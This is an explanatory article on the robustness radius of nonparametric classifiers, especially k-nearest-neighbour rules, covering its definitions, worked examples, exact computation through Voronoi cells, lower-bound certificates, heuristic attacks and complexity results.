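# The robustness radius of nonparametric classifiers and the interior of decision regions

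## What is the robustness radius of a classifier at a point?

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns a label to every input, such as an animal's name to a photograph. The robustness radius of a classifier at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Changes smaller than the radius don't affect the label. If the radius is tiny, someone can change the label by altering the input slightly, and the altered input is usually called an adversarial example.

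Interest in the robustness radius grew out of a finding about neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image, chosen to maximise a network's prediction error, could make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defined a classifier's robustness at a point as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its label, which is the robustness radius under another name. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) describes similar weaknesses that researchers have since found in systems that recognise traffic signs, speakers and the sentiment of a text.

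The problem remains unsolved in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys models hardened against such attacks. One of the benchmarks is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where the attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The most robust model labels 93.6% of the untouched photographs correctly and 75.28% under attack. The averages over all 98 hardened models are 87.49% and 53.44%.

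In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a convolutional network (the type common in image recognition) with random weights usually changes its label within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d of the input x, where d is the number of coordinates and ‖x‖ the length of x. A linear classifier shows where that scale comes from. If the label is the sign of w·x for some vector w, the boundary between the labels is the plane w·x = 0, which lies at distance |w·x|/‖w‖ from x. When w points in a random direction, |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, so the radius is about ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 coordinates, this is a little under 2% of the length of the input. The theorem holds up to a constant factor, for a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, and it does not cover trained networks.

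### The setting

Let f be a classifier on a d-dimensional input space X. The points that f gives the same label form a decision region. The robustness radius of f at a point x is the distance from x to the edge of the decision region that contains x.

A norm measures the size of a change, and the robustness radius depends on which norm is used. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The maximum norm, used for the figure of 8/255, is the largest change in any single coordinate. A shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 photograph has Euclidean length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, whereas Bunzel's Euclidean benchmark on the same photographs allows the attacker only 0.5. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without its norm. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) use the Euclidean norm in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to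 Adversarial Examples*, but note that their analysis extends to other distances. Later work on nonparametric classifiers took several of its basic definitions from this paper.

A nonparametric classifier predicts from stored training points near the input x. The simplest is the k-nearest-neighbour rule, or k-NN. Given n training points with labels 0 or 1, it finds the k points closest to x and adds up their labels. It outputs 1 if the sum is at least k/2 and 0 otherwise. With k = 1, it copies the label of the closest point.

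Training and test inputs come from a probability distribution μ on X. The support of μ is the set of points around which every ball has positive probability, which is roughly the part of space where data can occur. Labels can be random even when the input is fixed. For example, one task in Wang and colleagues' experiments was to tell from seven physical measurements whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, was older than 10.5 years, and two abalones with the same measurements can differ in age. The label probability η(x) is the probability that the label is 1 when the input is x. The Bayes classifier, usually written g, outputs 1 where η(x) ≥ 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. No classifier has higher accuracy, because g picks the likelier label at each x. It is an ideal, since nobody knows η outside of invented examples.

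All the definitions are easy to compute in this invented example. Let the inputs be uniform on the interval [0, 1] and let η(x) = x. An input of 0.8 then has label 1 with probability 0.8, an input of 0.5 is equally likely to have either label, and the Bayes classifier outputs 1 when x ≥ 0.5.

### The definition

Write B(x, r) for the ball of all points within distance r of x. Wang and colleagues define the robustness radius as

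ρ(f, x) = inf { r : some x′ in X ∩ B(x, r) has f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

In the example, ρ(g, 0.8) = 0.3, and in general ρ(g, x) = |x − 1/2|. The definition needs an infimum (the greatest lower bound) because no differently labelled point is closest to 0.8. The point 0.5 has label 1, so the differently labelled points all lie below it, and the distances from 0.8 to points such as 0.49 and 0.499 approach 0.3 without reaching it. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) uses a minimum instead, and allows any norm and any number of classes. The two versions agree whenever a closest differently labelled point exists.

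If ρ(f, x) = r, no change to x smaller than r can alter the label, regardless of the attacker's method or knowledge. The guarantee applies to a classifier that has already been trained. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the attacker knows the training data and every parameter but cannot tamper with the training. Because x′ ranges over the whole input space, a differently labelled point counts even if it lies in a region where data never occur.

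The definition does not use the true label, so a classifier can be wrong at x and still have a large radius there. At x = 0.9, the Bayes classifier outputs 1 with radius 0.4, but one in ten examples at that input has label 0. A classifier that reverses the Bayes classifier, outputting 0 from 0.5 upwards and 1 below, has the same boundary and therefore the same radius as the Bayes classifier at every input, but it is right only a quarter of the time.

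A classifier can also have a small radius at a point without making any errors. Suppose the labels had no randomness and the true label switched at 0.5. An error-free classifier would have radius 0.01 at 0.51, as it should, because the true label changes at that distance. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted existing definitions of adversarial robustness by what they compare with the classifier's label at the altered input x′. The robustness radius uses the classifier's own label at x, while other definitions use the true label at x or at x′. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the true label at x′, because only that definition guarantees that a successful attack causes a misclassification.

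The definitions can give very different distances, as in a case they worked out in full. Inputs are random strings of zeros and ones, distance is the number of flipped bits, and the true rule and the learned rule each output 1 exactly when certain bits are all 1. For a learned rule that checks m bits, the average distance to a change of prediction is m/2 + 2^(−m), whatever the true rule is. If the two rules differ, the average distance to an actual mistake is at most one more than the number of bits in the shorter rule. So if the learned rule checks 20 bits and the true one checks 2, an attacker needs about ten flips on average to change the prediction, but at most three on average to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong. The radius would greatly overstate safety from error here, because it measures only the stability of the predicted label, and correctness has to be assessed separately.

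### From one point to a whole distribution

The robustness radius is a local quantity, and only a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, can have a radius of at least some fixed r > 0 at every point of the space. If f gives different labels to two points u and v, we can divide the line segment between them into steps shorter than r. The label changes across at least one step, so the radius at both ends of that step is less than r. This argument requires the segment to stay inside the input space, as it does in [0, 1] or in all of d-dimensional space. In the running example, the Bayes classifier fails the requirement at 0.5, where its radius is 0.

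Wang and colleagues therefore ask for robustness only at inputs that data are likely to produce. The robustness of f at radius r with respect to μ is

R(f, r, μ) = Pr( ρ(f, x) ≥ r ), with x drawn from μ.

For the Bayes classifier in the example, the inputs with radius at least 0.1 are those in [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], so R = 0.8. A constant classifier has R = 1 at every radius, because it gives every input the same label, which makes its robustness radius infinite. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that labels every input "dog", which is perfectly robust but quite unreliable.

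Astuteness repairs this by requiring the label to be right as well:

Ast(f, r) = Pr( ρ(f, x) ≥ r and f(x) = y ), with the example (x, y) drawn from the data distribution.

At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. To calculate it, Yang and colleagues rewrite it as a sum of integrals. For each label, take the points that f gives that label with radius at least r, and integrate over them the probability that the label is correct. For the Bayes classifier in the example, the probability of being correct is x on the right half of the interval and 1 − x on the left half. The accuracy is

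∫ (1 − x) dx over [0, 0.5] + ∫ x dx over [0.5, 1] = 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75.

For astuteness at r = 0.1, the same integrals run over the shorter intervals:

∫ (1 − x) dx over [0, 0.4] + ∫ x dx over [0.6, 1] = 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64.

The other 36% of examples fall into three groups. In 11% of all examples, the classifier is right but the input lies within 0.1 of the boundary. In 16%, it is wrong and the input has a radius of at least 0.1. In the remaining 9%, it is wrong and the input lies within 0.1 of the boundary. Zhang and colleagues use the adversarial risk, the probability that some change to the input of size at most r produces a label other than y. This is one minus astuteness, here 0.36, except that inputs at distance exactly r from another label may count differently. They also define the boundary susceptibility, the share of inputs whose predicted label such a change can alter, whether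 or not the original prediction was right. In the example, it is 11% plus 9%, or 20%.

For a radius r up to 1/2, the astuteness of the Bayes classifier is 3/4 − r − r². The classifier that always outputs 1 is right half the time and never changes its label, so its astuteness is 1/2 at every radius.

| Radius r | Share of inputs with Bayes radius at least r | Astuteness of the Bayes classifier | Astuteness of "always 1" |
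|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Beyond r ≈ 0.207, the constant classifier has the higher astuteness. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives a more extreme example, also with inputs uniform on [0, 1]. There, η crosses one half so often that every input is within distance r of points where η is above one half and points where it is below. The Bayes classifier then has astuteness 0, while the constant classifier again has 1/2. So the most accurate classifier and the most astute classifier can be very different, and a method that converges to the first may not converge to the second.

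Astuteness is harder to measure than accuracy because, besides labelled test examples, it requires a certificate for each example, meaning a proven lower bound on the radius. Exact computation can supply this certificate for some classifiers, including nearest-neighbour rules. A failed attack does not prove such a bound, since a better attack may succeed. Bunzel's 75.28% is therefore an upper limit on that model's astuteness on the test photographs. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty in their 2018 experiments, which relied on standard attacks.

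### Three sources of fragility

Wang and colleagues give three possible reasons why a trained classifier would have small radii at ordinary inputs. They model these on the statistical distinction between bias (error that remains however much data there is) and variance (error due to chance in a finite sample). In slides for a 2017 talk with the same title as the paper, Chaudhuri labelled the three reasons "data distribution", "too few samples" and "bad algorithm".

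With unlimited data, only the effect of the distribution remains. Let A(Sₙ) be the classifier that a training procedure A produces from a sample Sₙ of n examples. Distributional robustness at radius r is the limit of the expected value of R(A(Sₙ), r, μ) as n goes to infinity. In the running example, a procedure whose decision regions converge to those of the Bayes classifier has distributional robustness 0.8 at r = 0.1, because the inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 are not robust at this radius even with more data.

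A small sample can reduce the radius further. Suppose the training set holds only three points, 0.1 and 0.4 with label 0 and 0.9 with label 1. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule switches labels at 0.65, halfway between 0.4 and 0.9, so the radius at 0.8 drops from 0.3 to 0.15. The corresponding notion, finite sample robustness, describes R(A(Sₙ), r, μ) at a given n, usually with a bound that holds with high probability over the sample.

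Two training algorithms can produce classifiers with very different radii from the same data. A training point near 0.8 has label 0 one time in five. A rule that copies the nearest neighbour's label reproduces every such label, while a majority vote over many neighbours can outvote it. The three sources are less separate than bias and variance would suggest, because the algorithm A also appears in the formulas for the other two notions.

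Which of them is responsible in practice is partly an empirical question. For images, overlap between the classes seems a poor explanation. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examined four image datasets and found that differently labelled images lie at least 2r apart, with r well above the perturbation sizes usual in experiments. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* puts r at roughly three to seven times the usual perturbation size, so the separation distance 2r is roughly six to fourteen times that size. For data like these, a classifier with astuteness 1 at radius r exists in principle, though differently labelled images outside the datasets could lie closer together. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also doubt that real classes lie very close together. For nonparametric classifiers, they mostly blame the training algorithms,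 which decades of research had tuned for accuracy, perhaps at the expense of robustness.

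## How is the radius computed for nearest neighbours, and when is the result a certificate?

Suppose an attacker changes the label of an input x by moving it a distance of 2. The robustness radius at x is then at most 2, but it may be much smaller, since a better attack might move x only 0.1. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the radius, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound. An optimal attack always finds the nearest point with a different label, so the distance it moves x is the radius. Yang and colleagues point out that an optimal attack is also a certificate, because no shorter move changes the label.

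For neural networks, the gap between the two bounds can be very wide. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019), Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on handwritten digits from MNIST. The attacker could shift every pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack caused errors on 81.68% of the test images, and the verification method certified none, so the network's astuteness was between 0 and 18.32%. For the 1-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) rule, both bounds gave an error of 27.06%, so its astuteness was exactly 72.94%. Its radius can be calculated exactly because its decision regions have a simple geometry. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not conclude that 1-NN is the better model, since it made more errors on the untouched digits (3.41% against 1.07%) and they expect it to do badly on photographs such as those in CIFAR-10.

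### Two lower bounds for a single neighbour

In a small example of the calculation, the test point x is (0, 0) in the plane and the training set has three points. Two of them, at (0, 1) and (2, −1), belong to the class that 1-NN assigns to x, whether or not that class is correct. The third, at (3, 0), belongs to the other class. Their distances from x are 1, √5 ≈ 2.24 and 3, so 1-NN gives x the label of (0, 1).

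The simplest certificate needs only the distance s to the nearest same-class point and the distance t to the nearest other-class point. If the attacker moves x by a distance δ, the nearest same-class point ends up at most s + δ away. Every other-class point remains at least t − δ away. The label cannot change as long as s + δ < t − δ, so

ρ(f, x) ≥ (t − s)/2.

In the example, this triangle bound is (3 − 1)/2 = 1.00. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, proved that the bound holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, even on a space where inputs cannot be added. They study classifiers that compare the input with labelled reference points, or prototypes. 1-NN is the special case in which every training point is a prototype.

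The triangle bound is conservative because it allows for a single step that takes x directly away from the same-class point and directly towards the other-class point. Such a step exists only if x lies on the segment between them, in which case the bound is exact. In the example, (0, 1) is above x and (3, 0) is to the right, so no such step exists.

With Euclidean distance, we can take the directions into account. The points that are equally far from a same-class point a and an other-class point c form a plane (in two dimensions, a line) that cuts the segment between a and c in half at a right angle. To get closer to c than to a, the attacker must cross this bisecting plane. Its distance from x is

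(‖x − c‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖c − a‖).

For a = (0, 1), the distance is (9 − 1)/(2√10) ≈ 1.26. For a = (2, −1), it is (9 − 5)/(2√2) ≈ 1.41. To make c the nearest training point, the attacker has to cross both lines, so the radius is at least the larger distance, 1.41. The same-class point farther from x gives the better bound.

If there are several other-class points, the attacker can choose the easiest one. For each other-class point c, we therefore compute the largest plane distance over all same-class points a, and the plane bound is the smallest of these values. If x is on the far side of a plane, that plane's distance counts as 0.

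The plane bound is never worse than the triangle bound, as Voráček and Hein also proved. The reason is visible when we factorise the numerator. Writing s and t for the distances from x to a and c, the plane distance equals

(t − s)/2 × (t + s)/‖c − a‖.

The triangle inequality gives ‖c − a‖ ≤ t + s, so the second factor is at least 1. In the example, the factor is 4/√10, which raises the bound from 1.00 to 1.26 using only the nearest same-class point. This version of the plane bound takes about as much computation as the triangle bound, since it needs one pass over the training data. Checking every pair of same-class and other-class points takes longer but can raise the bound further, here to 1.41.

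The plane bound is sometimes already the exact radius, and this is quick to check. The check uses the point nearest to x on the bisecting plane of the pair that produced the bound. If that point is at least as close to c as to every same-class point, an attacker can reach the edge of the other class there, so the bound is exact. Voráček and Hein found that this happens often in practice. The check fails in our example. The nearest point on the bisecting line of (2, −1) and (3, 0) is (1, 1), which is √5 away from both of them but only 1 away from (0, 1), so x would keep its label there.

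### The exact radius

The attacker has to satisfy both conditions at once. Call the coordinates of the altered input u and v. The condition that (u, v) is at least as close to (3, 0) as to (0, 1) is

(u − 3)² + v² ≤ u² + (v − 1)².

The squares of u and v cancel, leaving 3u − v ≥ 4. Similarly, the comparison with (2, −1) gives u + v ≥ 2. The point nearest to the origin that satisfies both inequalities is (1.5, 0.5), where the two boundary lines meet. Its distance from the origin, √2.5 ≈ 1.58, is the robustness radius.

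These inequalities describe a Voronoi cell, the set of locations closer to one training point than to any other. 1-NN gives one label to each cell, so its decision regions are unions of cells, and the radius at x is the distance to the nearest cell with a different label. Each cell is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore a convex polyhedron. Finding the nearest point of a convex polyhedron is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Wang, Liu and colleagues solve one such program for each training point c outside x's class and take the smallest answer. They compare c only with the training points in x's class. Omitting the other comparisons does not change the smallest answer, because a location closer to c than to every point in x's class gets a different label from x even if some third point is closer still.

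This approach avoids constructing the whole Voronoi diagram, which takes time of order n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉ for n points in d dimensions. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the exponent would be 392. In contrast, a single cell is described by at most n − 1 inequalities in any dimension.

Solving the dual of the quadratic program also produces certificates. Any point that satisfies all the inequalities in the example is an attack or lies on the boundary of the set of attacks, so its distance from the origin is an upper bound on the radius. Combining the inequalities gives a lower bound. Adding 3u − v ≥ 4 and u + v ≥ 2 gives 4u ≥ 6, so the attacker has to move at least 1.5, which is a better bound than either inequality gives alone. If we multiply the second inequality by 3 before adding, we get 6u + 2v ≥ 10. The line 6u + 2v = 10 lies at distance 10/√40 ≈ 1.58 from the origin, which matches the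 exact radius, so no other weights can give a better bound.

Finding the best weights is called the dual problem. Any non-negative weights give a valid lower bound, and putting all the weight on one inequality gives the plane bound. A program that stops before finding the best weights therefore still gives a certificate, if it has a set of weights for every other-class point. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that the bound from the best weights always equals the exact distance, as long as no same-class point coincides with the other-class point.

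| Calculation in the example | Result | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle bound | 1.00 | certificate |
| Bisecting line with (0, 1) | 1.26 | certificate |
| Bisecting line with (2, −1) | 1.41 | certificate |
| Sum of the two inequalities | 1.50 | certificate |
| Nearest point of the cell | 1.58 | exact radius |
| Moving straight towards (3, 0) | 2.00 | attack |

Real data can require too many programs to solve them all. An MNIST test image has about 54,000 training images of other classes, and Wang, Liu and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds for one program with 6,000 training points. They reduced the work with lower bounds that are quick to compute. Their algorithm first solves the program for the nearest other-class image, which gives an upper bound on the radius. It can then skip any other-class image whose plane bound is larger than that upper bound. On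 average, 2.53 programs per test image remained and the computation took 8.3 seconds. When the images were not first sorted by distance, 25.49 programs remained and the time rose to 36.7 seconds.

The programs are also easy to solve for their size. In a sample of 100, the programs had about 7,600 inequalities on average, but only about 50 had a non-zero weight in the solution. The planes of the other inequalities do not touch the nearest point. A solver can take advantage of this by adjusting one weight at a time, always choosing the one expected to give the largest improvement.

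The exact radius depends on which points count as inputs. The nearest point of a cell might have a pixel darker than black, which no real image has. Voráček and Hein add the limits on pixel values as further inequalities. These cannot reduce the distance to the cell, so the certificates are at least as large and remain valid for real images.

### How far attacks overstate the radius

In the example, the attack that moves x straight towards (3, 0) crosses the line for (0, 1) at (1.33, 0) but doesn't cross the line for (2, −1) until (2, 0). It therefore moves x a distance of 2.00, which is 26% more than the true radius. Sitawarin and Wagner wrote in 2019 that the smallest perturbation always lies on a straight line between the test point and a training point of another class. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that this is false and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

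A slight change to the example makes the error very large. Suppose the only same-class point is (2.99, −0.17), with the other-class point still at (3, 0). The two points are almost equally far from x, and the line equidistant from them passes about 0.09 from the origin. However, the attack moves nearly parallel to this line, so it travels 1.55 before crossing it and overestimates the radius by a factor of 17.

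In experiments on real data, the errors are smaller but still substantial. The following table gives mean Euclidean distances from Wang, Liu and colleagues' comparison, which used 100 correctly classified test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format. The times are totals for the 100 MNIST images.

| Method | Type of result | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Time (seconds) |
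|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane bound | lower bound | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 |
| All necessary programs | exact | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 |
| Programs for the 10 nearest other-class images | upper bound | 1.491 | 1.128 | 108 |
| Attack on a smoothed version of 1-NN | upper bound | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 |
| Straight line, best of 10 targets | upper bound | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 |
| Straight line towards a class average | upper bound | 4.561 | 4.179 | 41 |

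The plane bound recovers 92% of the mean radius on MNIST and 95% on Fashion-MNIST, so a certificate that takes fairly little compute is close to the exact radius for 1-NN. The exact method was also faster than the attack that tries ten straight lines, so there is little reason to rely on a heuristic attack for 1-NN with Euclidean distance on datasets of this size.

Yang and colleagues found larger discrepancies with a different measure of distance, the maximum norm. They too compute exact radii by going through the polyhedra on which a classifier is constant, an approach they call a region-based attack. In one experiment, they used principal component analysis to reduce each MNIST image to 25 coordinates, then trained 1-NN to distinguish ones from sevens.

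Over 100 correctly classified test images, the exact mean radius was 0.070. Three heuristics overstated it by a factor of 2.3 to 3.7. Moving towards the nearest other-class point gave 0.161, an attack that can only query the classifier gave 0.251, and an attack on a smoothed substitute gave 0.262. These distances are in the 25 derived coordinates, so 0.070 does not mean a 7% change in a pixel's brightness, and we can't compare it with the distances in the table above.

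The size of the error also varied with the data. For two classes of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, the exact mean was 0.029 and the heuristics gave 0.080 to 0.187. For an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, the exact mean was 0.058 and the best heuristic came fairly close, at 0.070. So no fixed correction factor can convert a heuristic attack's result into the exact radius. Heuristic attacks can also mislead comparisons between defences, because a defence may appear to enlarge the radius when it has only made a weak attack less effective.

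### Why the distance measure matters for the computation

The calculations above depend on the squares cancelling, which happens only if the classifier uses Euclidean distance to find neighbours. Measuring the attacker's perturbation by the maximum norm or the sum norm (the sum of the absolute coordinate changes) leaves the cells polyhedral and only changes the quadratic program to a linear one.

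Voráček and Hein worked out all nine combinations of these three norms for 1-NN and prototype classifiers. "Polynomial" means that the time needed to compute the exact radius grows at most as a power of the input size. "NP-hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| Distance used by the classifier | Perturbation in sum norm | Perturbation in Euclidean norm | Perturbation in maximum norm |
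|---|---|---|---|
| Sum norm | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Euclidean | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Maximum norm | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, where they call it finding a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to an input that gives it a different label. They proved that when both the classifier and the attacker use the sum norm, the problem is hard even if the training set has only one point in each class.

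Their proof starts from the packing problem of deciding whether a set of items within a weight limit can have at least half the total value. Each item becomes one coordinate. Raising that coordinate from 0 to the item's weight uses that much of the attacker's budget and moves the input towards the other class in proportion to the item's value. The attacker succeeds exactly when the chosen items are worth at least half the total. An efficient way to compute the radius would therefore solve the packing problem efficiently too.

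Problems that are hard in the worst case can still be solved quickly on ordinary data. In experiments with k = 1, Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers to find explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points, even for the NP-hard problems. For one black-and-white image of a 4, the smallest change that made 1-NN classify it as a 9 was flipping 13 of its 784 pixels, so the radius was 13 when distance is the number of flipped pixels.

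The triangle bound still holds for all these distances when the classifier and the attacker use the same one. If the exact radius takes too long to compute, the bound gives a certificate quickly, though it may be much smaller than the radius.

### More than one neighbour

When k is greater than 1, the label depends on a set of k training points. The order-k Voronoi cell of such a set is the region where those points are the k nearest neighbours, so the label is constant throughout the cell. With Euclidean distance, the cell is again a convex polyhedron. It is defined by k(n − k) inequalities, because each of the k points must be closer to the input than each of the other n − k points.

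The number of possible cells grows very quickly, since a training set of size n has "n choose k" subsets of size k. A set of 1,000 training points has about 166 million subsets when k = 3 and more than 8 trillion when k = 5. Many of the cells may be empty, but an exhaustive search still has to check them.

Barceló and colleagues proved that, under Euclidean distance, the exact radius can still be computed in polynomial time for every fixed k. The exponent in the running time grows with k, and they showed that this is probably unavoidable. If k is part of the input, deciding whether the radius is below a given value is NP-complete.

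The proof starts from the problem of finding m nodes that are all connected to each other in a network where every node has the same number of connections. Each node becomes a training point of the other class, placed so that all these points are equally far from the test point and connected nodes are slightly closer to each other than unconnected ones. Barceló and colleagues then put m same-class points at or very near the test point and set k = 2m − 1. To change the label, the attacker must move the test point until it is as close to m of the other-class points as to the same-class cluster. The move is slightly shorter if those m nodes are all connected to each other. Anyone who could compute the radius precisely could therefore tell whether such a group of nodes exists, and computer scientists know of no fast method for finding one when m is large.

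Lower bounds are much easier to obtain. With two classes and odd k, a majority requires m = (k + 1)/2 votes. The triangle bound becomes half the difference between the distance to the m-th nearest other-class point and the distance to the m-th nearest same-class point. If the input moves by less than this bound, m same-class points are still closer than the m-th nearest other-class point.

Wang, Liu and colleagues derived a corresponding plane bound. For the attacker to win the vote, at least m of the k nearest neighbours must be other-class points, which leaves room for at most m − 1 same-class points. Each of those other-class points must therefore be closer to the perturbed input than all but at most m − 1 of the same-class points. To achieve this for a given other-class point, the attacker must move the input at least as far as that point's m-th largest plane distance. Since this must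 hold for at least m other-class points, the m-th smallest of these distances across all other-class points is a lower bound on the radius. The computation time does not depend on k.

The bounds worsen as k grows. On a version of MNIST with only the digits 0 and 8, the mean lower bound fell slightly from 2.268 at k = 1 to 2.183 at k = 9, while the best attack's mean distance rose from 2.494 to 3.786. The gap widened from 0.23 to 1.60, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the true radius increased with k.

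A better search can reduce the upper bound. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm, GeoAdEx, that starts in the order-k cell containing the test point x and lists the cell's walls by distance from x. It then crosses the nearest wall, adds the new cell's walls to the list, and repeats. Crossing a wall replaces one of the k neighbours. When the nearest remaining wall borders a cell with a different label, the algorithm has found the exact radius.

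If this search runs out of time, it still provides a certificate. The algorithm has explored everything up to the last wall it removed from the list, so the distance to that wall is a lower bound on the radius. The length of the shortest successful change found so far is an upper bound. Few other attacks on k-NN provide both bounds when they stop early.

For large datasets, even finding the boundaries of a single cell takes too long. The practical version of GeoAdEx therefore checks only a limited number of training points near the current neighbours. It may miss a cell, so it guarantees neither an exact radius nor a lower bound. The changes it finds do alter the label, so their sizes are upper bounds on the radius.

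Sitawarin and colleagues compared this version with three other attacks on seven datasets. It had the smallest mean distance on all seven for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four of them for k = 7. The average reductions relative to the best competitor were 11%, 8% and 4%. The largest reduction was on the Diabetes dataset, where the mean for k = 3 fell from 0.1055 to 0.0786. The previously best attack had therefore overstated the mean radius there by at least a third, since 0.0786 is itself only an upper bound. GeoAdEx sometimes took ten times as long as the next-best attack. In runs of about one second per test point on two of the datasets, at least one competitor was both faster and more accurate.

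### Verification of whole regions

Other methods start with a perturbation size r and check whether any input within that distance of x can get a different label. Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella (2024), in *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation*, used abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that runs a program on a simplified description of many inputs at once. In the simplest case, the description is an interval for each coordinate, and the intervals together form a box around x.

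*Robustness Verification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, the documentation for the tool kNAVe, describes how the tool computes a region that contains every permitted perturbation and returns all the labels that k-NN might give there. The list may include labels that never occur, but it cannot omit one that does, so a list with only one label proves that the prediction is stable. A list with several labels does not settle whether the prediction is stable.

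The earlier example shows how interval reasoning can fail to certify a robust input. If both coordinates of x vary between −0.5 and 0.5, the distance to (0, 1) is at most 1.58 and the distance to (3, 0) is at least 2.5, so the label cannot change. If they vary between −1 and 1, the distance to (0, 1) can be as large as 2.24 and the distance to (3, 0) as small as 2, so these ranges alone cannot rule out a change of label. However, no single input produces both extremes, because the largest distance to (0, 1) occurs at the corners (−1, −1) and (1, −1), while the smallest distance to (3, 0) occurs at (1, 0). The true radius in the maximum norm is 1.5, because adding the two inequalities gives u ≥ 1.5, and the corner (1.5, 0.5) attains this bound.

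Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella also use zonotopes, symmetric polyhedra that can record linear relations between coordinates and so preserve some of the information that separate intervals lose. In their experiments on several benchmark datasets, the tool could prove stability precisely and efficiently. They also applied the method to individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive the same decision.

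A method like this is sound (every input it certifies is robust) but incomplete (it can fail to certify robust inputs). *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) presents a method that is both sound and complete. It divides the space into hypercubes and builds a graph whose nodes are training points and whose links record which points can be closer than others to the perturbed input. The method follows paths of k points through the graph to find the labels that can occur. On widely used datasets, it certified significantly more inputs than earlier tools while remaining scalable.

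If an incomplete tool certifies 80% of the test inputs at radius r, the other 20% may be fragile, or the tool may be too weak to prove that they are robust. With a complete method, each of the remaining 20% has a differently labelled input within radius r, so the rate depends on the classifier and not on the strength of the tool. A complete test can also locate the radius by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. If the label is safe at r = 1 but not at r = 2, the next test is at 1.5, and ten such tests narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width.

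The hardness result of Barceló and colleagues limits how far exact methods can scale. It concerns Euclidean perturbations with large k, so it is consistent with good running times on benchmark data with modest k. When k is large, a user may have to accept a gap between the best certificate and the best attack.

### What a certificate leaves out

Like the radius, a certificate does not depend on whether the label is correct. Voráček and Hein set the radius to 0 for misclassified points, while Yang and colleagues and Wang, Liu and colleagues averaged over only the correctly classified test points. That average can rise even if the classifier gets fewer points right. It also does not show how many points have a radius above a given threshold, which is needed to calculate astuteness.

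A certificate in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another. The example has a radius of 1.58 in the Euclidean norm, 1.50 in the maximum norm and 2.00 in the sum norm. A shift of size ε in each of d coordinates has Euclidean length ε√d, so a Euclidean certificate of r guarantees only r/√d in the maximum norm. For the example, this gives 1.12, well below the true 1.50. On MNIST, the mean Euclidean radius of 1.491 guarantees only 0.053 in the maximum norm. Yet Wang, Liu and colleagues calculated directly in the maximum norm and found that 72.94% of the test images were correctly classified and safe against shifts of 0.1. It is therefore better to compute the certificate in the norm that matches the expected threat.

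Some changes don't fit any of these norms. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees may alter most of its pixels considerably, even though a person would hardly notice. Certificates under learned distances are meant to follow human judgements of similarity more closely, but they have their own difficulties. Arithmetic can also create a gap, because the proofs assume exact real numbers while a deployed program rounds its results. When two neighbours are nearly tied, a rounding error could change which one appears closer.

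The certificate also assumes that the training data stay the same. In the example, an attacker who inserts an other-class point at (0.5, 0) changes the label of x without changing x itself. Deleting (0, 1) leaves the label of x unchanged but reduces the radius from 1.58 to 1.41. The effect of deletion depends on which points are removed, and defenders can enlarge the radius by pruning the training data.

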